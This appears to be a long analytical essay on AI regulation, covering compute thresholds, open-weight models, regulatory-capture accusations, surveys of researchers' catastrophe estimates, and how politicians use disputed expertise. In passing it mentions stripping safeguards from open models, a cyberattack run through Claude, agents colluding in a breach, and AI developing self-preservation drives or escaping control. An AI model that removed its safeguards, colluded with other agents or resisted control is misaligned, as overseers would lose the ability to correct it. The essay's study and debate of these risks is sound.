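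Ng thinks regulating AI models by size makes as little sense as regulating motors by horsepower. He grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power an armed drone or the equipment in a bioweapons lab. Likewise, small and large models can both give bad medical advice.

The comparison is only half right, because a stronger motor does the same thing with more force, whereas models trained with more computation have often been able to do things that smaller ones could not do at all. Ng is right, though, that size is a poor stand-in for danger, and the problem has grown since he wrote. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei writes in the Anthropic statement that this takes much less computation than training from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best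 American ones. A distilled model could therefore fall below a computation threshold while being nearly as capable as a model above it. Developers also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which a count of training computation leaves out. And as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models.

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this, because they use a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look. A developer can calculate a model's training computation in advance, when nobody can yet measure its abilities, and a regulator can check the figure against the chips and time used. A university laboratory or a start-up with a small budget knows at once that it is exempt. Tests then show whether a model above the threshold is dangerous, so the developer of a harmless one only has to do some testing and paperwork.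 The European Commission can add a dangerous model below the threshold to the list on other grounds, such as its capabilities. Ng's alternative, counting users, works only after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

Newer proposals combine computation thresholds with financial ones. The Korean journalist 이 reports in *앤스로픽·오픈AI 'AI 감속론'의 속내는?* that the framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research and development spending. This protects small developers better than a threshold on computation alone. It also creates a second gap, since a company could distill a dangerous model and still fall below both financial thresholds.

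### Weights that nobody can take back

The objection that has most united academics and start-ups is that such rules would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. A law might make developers liable for harm that others do with their models, or require them to be able to shut a model down. A company can comply while the model runs on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, strangers can modify the model and run copies the company never sees, so a cautious lawyer would advise it not to publish. Universities and small firms would then lose access to models they could not afford to train themselves. Fei-Fei Li made this a large part of her case against SB 1047.

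LeCun adds a political argument. He told a 2026 United Nations conference on open source that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, that every such system is biased, and that a few American and Chinese companies should not supply them all (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He wants a variety of assistants for the same reason democracies want a variety of newspapers. Most countries can't build a leading model alone, so he advises Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared one. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) explains that the participants' data would stay where it is.

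LeCun gained an example in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's closed models. No government can do that to a model already on someone's own computer, an advantage that OhmyNews' *AI 통제하는 미국, 공짜로 AI 뿌리는 중국... 숨은 의도* (2026) pointed out to Korean readers. LeCun condemned the block even though he often attacks Anthropic. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at a Paris trade fair, as TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported.

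There is now good evidence that people want open models. Gordon (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders, but for many jobs the cheaper model is good enough. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, 이 found that open models' share of American users' tokens rose from 26% in September 2025 to 60% in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers compare models, so the economy as a whole has probably shifted less. According to OhmyNews, Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, counted 180,000 models that others had built from Qwen by January 2026.

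The evidence on misuse is patchier. JoongAng Ilbo's July 2024 interview with Ng, *딥페이크 음란물의 주범?*, notes that people often make deepfake pornography with open-source tools. Ng acknowledged the harm, said the benefits of open models were far larger, and praised a US Senate bill against sexual deepfakes made without consent. His support for the bill follows his rule about regulating uses, which suits a crime with an identifiable victim whom a court can compensate much better than it suits mass casualties.

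Most of what is known about graver harms concerns the means of causing them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, found that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove, that misuse of these models is harder to trace, and that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). LeCun told the United Nations audience that the cyber and biological dangers were "very widely overstated". In Seoul in October 2026, according to The Korea Times, he repeated his criticism of how language models handle the physical world, but said that they do well on predictable material such as code and mathematics. Cyberattacks rely on code, so the limits he describes are more reassuring about the biological danger than about the cyber danger.

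In a well-documented attack on computer networks, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model, Claude, so closed models can evidently be misused too. But Anthropic knew about the attack because it could see how customers were using Claude, and it could shut their accounts. If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model instead, perhaps nobody would have learned which one they used. The small number of documented cases of open-weight misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

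The main objection to the argument for open weights is that nobody can recall a released model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 supporting open weights, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company can. Ng had made the same point about open-source software, which is secure because people fix its faults quickly. The comparison fails because a fix works only if the user installs it. The owner of a web server wants the security update, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards will keep the old copy.

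The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, concludes that no bill can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risk. He was discussing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress whose full licensing scheme would cover only companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The first critic he read conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds later. Better drafting can do little about that fear, because it concerns how future regulators might use their power.

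Foreign models are a harder problem for advocates of limits. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, and a duty on American developers would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but admits in the Anthropic statement that it would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. Otherwise, a strict American law could stop American releases while anyone planning an attack downloaded a Chinese model instead.

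### Who gains from fear

LeCun and Ng also distrust the motives of companies that ask for rules. In late October 2023, just before Britain's summit on AI safety, Ng told *The Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. LeCun accused Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying". If their campaign succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI.

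Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He cited present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and a longer-term risk that very capable systems would escape control, and said he did not want to wait until the eve of something dangerous to start on rules. Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, which did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

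The word "inadvertently" makes LeCun's charge different from Ng's. Ng had questioned the motives behind the warnings, and Hinton's resignation is a fair answer to that, at least for Hinton. It doesn't answer LeCun, who was describing the warnings' effect, because even a sincere scientist can help to pass a law that protects Google.

LeCun has been less careful about Amodei. After Anthropic disclosed the Claude attack, he told Senator Chris Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei crazy and completely deluded in the October 2026 interview in which he dismissed extinction. In November he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to make open models illegal and stay in control. He also repeated his Ottoman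 comparison, though NDTV notes that historians have questioned accounts of the early bans on printing and that a sultan licensed a press in 1727. LeCun's accusations are hard to reconcile, because Amodei would believe his own warnings if he were deluded but need not if he were scheming.

Firms' actions are a better test of the regulatory capture charge than their characters. If the leading closed laboratories were using fear of AI to capture regulation, they should have supported strict bills. But OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies that LeCun accused in 2023 of trying to outlaw open models, opposed the first major bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as did Meta. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In July 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia signed a letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions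 on open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

The charge fits Anthropic better. It endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, and it wants mandatory testing. Amodei replies that he has never supported a ban on open weights and that less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, likens the testing Anthropic wants to a motor vehicle department for AI, where only large firms could afford to wait. Other critics add that a company that grows past Anthropic's proposed threshold would face an approval process of unknown length and cost, so founders might prefer to stay small. They also doubt that outside evaluators could do their work once a developer has published its weights. These objections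 are reasonable, and none depends on Amodei being dishonest.

The larger firms have moved closer during 2026 to the pattern the skeptics warned about. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry polices itself, and told Axios that the other major laboratory heads broadly agreed (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Such a body could give incumbents a say over their own competitors, so the skeptics' warning deserves more weight now than in 2024. The White House has so far gone the other way. The voluntary review scheme it settled on in August 2026 covers only closed models, although Anthropic wanted open ones included.

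*What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (Malone, 2026), a partisan newsletter essay that sides with the skeptics on regulatory capture, compares AI rules to federal meat inspection. The big Chicago meatpackers supported inspection from 1891 because it helped them back into European markets, and the law of 1906 extended its costs to smaller rivals. The parallel is a good one, but the meat was dirty even though the big packers profited from inspection.

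### The premise about catastrophe

The objections to compute thresholds would apply even if catastrophe were likely. Someone who expected a catastrophe would be especially worried about distilled models that fall below the threshold. The warning about regulatory capture would also apply, as long as it concerns a rule's effects and not its supporters' motives. Both the objections and the warning are reasons to write a rule differently.

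Regulating only the uses of AI is enough if the worst harms come through products that an agency can inspect, but it is a serious mistake if one user or one laboratory test could kill a great many people. The argument for open-weight models also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, because the benefits are steady and widely shared, while the harm that critics fear is rare and irreversible. Its point about Chinese models holds however great the danger, because a law that attackers can easily get around does little good.

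Ng multiplied three probabilities to estimate the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 1 in 10 million. He gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity within a century, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems fail to expose or stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means to do it. He called the figures hypothetical and wanted government agencies to produce better ones.

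Multiplying the figures works only if each later one is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI able to plan human extinction might also be good at hiding from other systems, or those systems might share its faults. The agents in the Hugging Face breach worked together, but they all belonged to one company's test, so they are weak evidence of how rival systems would behave. If Ng's first figure stays the same and the other two rise to one half, the result is 1 in 4,000. In a world of eight billion people, that raises the expected deaths over a century from 800 to two million. A rule that delayed useful medical AI would be hard to defend if the expected toll were 800, and much easier if it were two million. Ng's calculation also covers only a takeover by AI. He gave no figure for a bioweapon, one of the main harms for which Amodei wants to test open models.

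## What do AI researchers as a whole believe?

In late October 2023, in a social media argument covered by DailyAI, LeCun told Max Tegmark, one of his opponents in the Toronto debate, that very few of their academic colleagues believed the doomsday scenarios. If he was right, a legislator could treat Hinton and Bengio as eminent exceptions. But LeCun could be right that few researchers think AI will probably destroy humanity and wrong that few think it has a real chance of doing so.

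### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey that could test his claim had closed a few days earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave between 5 and 24 October 2023. The team first released the results in January 2024. Katja Grace leads the work at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has run the survey four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI research venues. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% replied.

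Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. The second was how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%. The third limited the first question to the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%. All respondents also got a separate question about "extremely bad" results from machines that outperform people at everything, and 38% gave at least 10%.

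These numbers are rough. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have produced a lower figure than the first, but it produced a higher one. The forecasts of progress have a similar flaw. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. That 69-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

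Grace's team put the same questions to researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analyzed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. Across all three questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

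An invented example helps explain why the median doubled while the mean hardly moved. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is 17% because the 60% answer pulls it up. If the middle researcher moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the share giving at least 10% rises from two fifths to three fifths, but the mean rises by only one percentage point.

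Many people answered both surveys in round numbers, so the answers cluster at exactly 5% and 10%. Across the three questions, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51% between the surveys, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A headline saying that researchers' fear had doubled in a year would be badly misleading, even though the median did double.

The three figures also support different arguments. A skeptic can point out that the typical researcher in 2023 thought humanity had a 95% chance of coming through. An advocate of limits on AI can reply that about half of the field sees at least a 10% chance of the worst outcome. The mean depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates, so it doesn't describe the typical researcher's view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general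 question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

LeCun's claim therefore holds if it means that most of his colleagues do not think catastrophe is more likely than not. Only 26% of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 25% or higher, so at most about a quarter can have put it above 50%. But he was wrong, when he made the claim, to suggest that few of them take the possibility seriously.

Researchers can take a risk seriously without favoring a particular policy. When respondents were asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. In the 2023 survey, 55% thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Some of them must have meant the public's worries rather than their own.

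### Are the estimates inflated?

Worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about the future of AI, and self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of around 50% when the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question beforehand. But that audience knew what the event was about, while most of Grace's respondents did not know that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 continued to the end, so few unworried people can have quit when they reached the topic.

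AI Impacts found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. This is good evidence that a few enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it doesn't show what the 85% who never replied think. Portfolio reports that Grace's team also suspects researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

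The survey's wording is a more serious problem. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that someone should find out whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern, even if other surveys should cover other topics.

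Respondents who answer 5% may also not mean it literally. In an earlier study that AI Impacts discusses, researchers first showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, close to Ng's own figure of 1 in 10 million. AI Impacts replies that the effect has been found only once, and that someone with a tiny number in mind would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, and it makes a median of 5% hard to dismiss as a mistake. But an estimate that can fall so far when the question is asked differently is not a reliable measurement.

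In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked people who had published AI papers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. The results appear in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Existential risk was named by 3%, and a further 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with it. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

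The two survey groups have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hide how uncertain they are. AI Impacts objects to the low response rate of the University College London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put that rate at 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the survey, but they analyzed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%.

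The surveys' results conflict less than the dispute suggests. A person who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in some future decade may well worry more about fake videos at the next election, which are nearly certain. In 2024, 83% of Grace's respondents found AI's help in spreading false information substantially or extremely concerning, while 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals. So the 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% dismiss existential risk, but a politician who cites the AI Impacts surveys to argue that extinction is the field's chief worry is misreading them.

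### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.) About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and estimates that 10% responded. He recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

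The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. These clusters are tendencies rather than fixed camps. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

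Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the argument behind Russell's coffee robot. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results section 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risk is overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

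The correlation between familiarity with AI safety and opinion is weak (r = −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion), and it doesn't establish that unfamiliarity causes low concern. If it did, advocates of limits could raise concern by getting researchers to read about AI safety. But low concern may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly. Safety researchers may also account for some of the correlation, because their jobs explain both their worry and their knowledge of the vocabulary. In so small a sample, ten of them could account for much of it.

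Knowing a term is also different from knowing the argument behind it. Half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence," which describes why such drives might emerge. LeCun, by contrast, publicly debated the coffee robot example with Russell and remained unconvinced.

Field ran one test that could have shown cause and effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on AI risk and, for comparison, a news story that did not mention it, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and they read for only a few minutes, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The larger AI Impacts survey also gives the theory little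 support. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had hardly thought about it.

### A long argument that changed few minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict events, arranged the project with 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, made up mostly of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

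The two groups discussed each other's reasons at length, and neither moved far toward the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that should change somebody's mind. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between them by about one percentage point. Since the disagreement survived such long discussion, ignorance of the other side's case cannot explain it. The result also gives government officials little reason to expect that a few more years of evidence will make the experts agree.

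The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, meaning extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether such harm could happen this century. That puts these skeptics closer to LeCun's view that rules are premature than to his view that catastrophe is very unlikely.

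### Who counts as an expert?

Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe vary widely depending on who is asked. Grace and colleagues compare their results with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the estimates range as follows.

| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | Grace and colleagues |
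| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | Grace and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 10% | Portfolio |

The last two rows should have higher estimates because they cover a broader outcome with no deadline. The tournament groups were also small, with only 15 general existential risk experts among them. Even so, the superforecasters' estimate was less than a tenth of those experts' estimate.

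The people who build AI systems clearly deserve a hearing, because they know how the systems work and have watched many confident predictions about AI fail. But the chance of extinction also depends on matters outside their field, such as how governments behave in a crisis or how hard it is to grow a virus. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, argues against the skeptics that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch of their subject, and that this no more qualifies them in AI safety than writing software makes someone an expert in cybersecurity. Researchers may also overestimate their field's prospects, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the likely biases of expert surveys.

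Yampolskiy's charge has some force against a skeptic who has never looked at the safety literature. It is weaker against LeCun or Mitchell, who have argued about that literature in public for years. Advocates of limits also have reason to be careful with the charge, because Hinton and Bengio, like LeCun, won their prizes for work on neural networks. Dismissing LeCun as the wrong sort of expert therefore undermines much of the authority that Hinton and Bengio gave the 2023 extinction statement.

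Safety researchers test models for deception and know the arguments on both sides better than most people who build AI. Critics reply that they chose the job because they were already worried. In Field's survey, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Seismologists also tend to think that earthquakes matter, but actual earthquakes eventually show whether a seismologist has exaggerated. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* in September 2026 that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A forecast of extinction can't be proved right in time to be useful, and forecasters can always say that the danger has not arrived yet.

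Unlike the other two groups, superforecasters have a public record of accurate forecasts, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on human extinction. They seem to doubt that serious harm from AI would lead to extinction more than they doubt the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters also expected models to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

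It makes more sense to divide the question by expertise than to choose a winner. When Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction, suggested to Scripps News that an AI might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory, the most useful reply came from Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology. He explained that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and timing, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. That point draws on his knowledge of biology, but neither he nor LeCun has special authority on whether a model would hide its intentions in a test, which is a question for the people who test models.

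Panels drawn from several fields are no less worried about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. However, they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction, and some of them had put themselves forward for the panel.

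### Can either camp claim a consensus?

Most researchers surveyed agree with the skeptics on one point, that today's methods are not enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main American association for AI, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's sample, only 27% believed that existing kinds of machine learning could produce it. A poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews, a commercial news site, suggests that most still held this view despite the advances of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% of them said in October that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

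In that poll, 64% still found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but the last AI Impacts survey predates the breaches of 2026, and there is little else so recent. It seems that a researcher can agree with LeCun about language models without sharing his confidence about what comes after them.

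There is no consensus that AI is safe, and LeCun was wrong to imply one. There is no consensus for legal limits either. Advocates of limits can fairly say that in late 2024 about half of published AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, but not that the field wants to slow down, because as many respondents wanted to speed up as to slow down. Researchers come closest to agreeing on the need for more AI safety research, which 72% of respondents wanted in the 2024 survey, as Ng did in 2023.

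## How do politicians and the public respond when experts disagree?

A legislator who waits for AI researchers to agree before voting on a bill may wait for decades. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) argues that politicians generally have to decide faster than scientists can reach a consensus. Social scientists have studied how politicians decide when experts disagree since the 1970s, when experts publicly opposed each other over power plants, airports and pesticides. Their work suggests several ways a dispute among experts can change a law, and one in which it changes politicians' speeches but has little effect on the law.

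### Runways, herbicides and immigration

*The Political Impact of Technical Expertise*, the classic 1975 study by the sociologist of science Dorothy Nelkin, compares two plans, one for a nuclear power plant on Cayuga Lake in New York State and one for a new runway at Logan Airport in Boston. Each developer presented technical studies as proof that its project was sound. Opponents then found their own experts, who questioned, for example, what the plant's warm water would do to the lake. These experts only had to raise enough doubt to end the developer's claim to be the only party that understood the subject, without having to prove that the project would do harm.

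Nelkin concluded that when experts disagree in public, they all lose influence, because people see that experts are fallible and that their advice rests partly on values. She also found that people accepted technical advice more because it fit the position they already held than because of its quality. The developers of the two projects she studied eventually gave up, but residents had protested against both projects too, so these cases cannot show how much the opposing experts contributed.

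In both disputes the developer needed approval, so doubt worked against the new technology. With AI, doubt mostly works in the technology's favor. A company in the United States needs no permit to train a model, so it is the advocates of limits who need politicians to act. LeCun therefore only has to convince a senator that the people who predict disaster don't know they are right, without having to show that human-level AI will be safe.

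In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas explained when experts succeed in shaping policy. Governments that are unsure what to do turn to epistemic communities, which are networks of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims. Members gain influence as they take up posts and advise officials. One of his cases was the ozone layer, where atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials helped bring about the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals destroying it.

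Hinton, Bengio and Russell fit this description fairly well, although they did not all sign the pause letter. The skeptics do not, because LeCun, Mitchell and Ng share some objections to their opponents' case but no single account of what will happen. In the 2023 Toronto debate, LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, while Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. Haas's theory implies that the skeptics would have trouble persuading governments to adopt any program they proposed. They could still stop the other side from being the only experts whom officials recognize.

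Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that more research often prolongs a dispute. Nature is so complicated that people can find sound facts to support several positions, and each discipline studies the part that suits its methods. In the argument over genetically modified crops, ecologists tended to stress what might spread through an ecosystem, and molecular biologists how precisely they could alter a plant. Both were doing good science, and further research gave each side more to cite. Sarewitz thought politicians should argue openly about the underlying values instead of waiting for scientists to settle the matter.

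The Hugging Face breach fits his account, since LeCun and his opponents each found support in the same investigation. But evidence sometimes ends an argument. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 gave governments a measured loss of ozone to respond to. There is no comparable measurement for loss of human control over AI, and an event that showed it directly might come too late to be useful.

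If expert advice rarely settles a dispute, politicians must also want it for other reasons. Rushefsky (1982) argued in *Technical Disputes* that disagreements among scientists give policymakers a "rationalization for any course of action". His example was the herbicide 2,4,5-T. He thought the experts disagreed about what counts as knowledge of a risk, so even a "science court" (a formal hearing for technical disputes) could not produce a verdict that both sides would accept. Nelkin (1986) called scientific expertise an essential political resource, and control of it a form of power, in *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie*.

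In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, Christina Boswell distinguishes three ways officials use research. They may use it to work out what to do, to make their organization look competent, or to support a position they already hold in a dispute. The distinction matters because all three uses can produce the same footnote in a public document. An official who needs research to make a decision has reason to study its content before deciding, while one who needs support can choose the position first and look for research afterwards.

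### Three patterns

These studies suggest three patterns to look for when AI scientists give politicians opposite advice. In a **stalemate**, politicians leave things as they are because experts disagree. Nelkin's work predicts this wherever there is doubt about the claims of the side that needs a decision. If this occurred, some politicians who had been open to a law should have become less supportive after the dispute became public, and given the disagreement as their reason. Typical evidence would be hearings with one scientist from each camp, followed by a call for more study.

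A bill's failure doesn't by itself show that expert disagreement influenced politicians, because all but a few percent of the bills introduced in the US Congress fail, including bills on which no scientist has an opinion. A politician who takes no side between Bengio and LeCun, and so passes nothing, can also seem neutral while giving LeCun most of what he asked for.

In **selective citation**, politicians cite the expert who supports what they had already decided. *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes* (Dotson) opens with Ted Cruz's 2015 Senate hearing on climate change, "Data or Dogma". Cruz presented himself as a defender of truth, and most of the witnesses he called disputed the mainstream view. Scientists do this too. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) describes a disputed climate paper whose conclusions people accepted or rejected depending on whether they opposed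 or supported the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

A politician who cites an expert to support a conclusion reached for other reasons can be expected to have held that position before the expert's advice, and to keep it even if the expert's reasons turn out to be weak. The politician may also ignore the rest of the advice. For example, a senator who quotes Ng's case for regulating applications but ignores his call for the largest platforms to open their data is probably citing him in this way.

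Selective citation can still affect the outcome. A governor who wants to veto a popular bill may hesitate if every well-known scientist supports it, but feel safe once a famous one objects. The scientist has then made the veto less politically risky without changing the governor's mind about AI. How much influence the scientist had depends on whether the governor would have vetoed the bill anyway, which even the governor may not know.

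**Revision** is the pattern in which expert criticism changes a rule without ending it. It suits objections to a particular rule, such as the complaint that a compute threshold will catch harmless models, because the drafters can respond by changing the threshold. It is hard to imagine a revision that would satisfy a scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary. Revision is the easiest pattern to trace because anyone can compare successive drafts. To be credited to a critic, a change should follow the criticism and answer it closely, and the sponsors should have had some reason to care what that critic thought. But companies often ask for the same amendments as scientists, so a change that matches a scientist's criticism may have been a response to companies instead.

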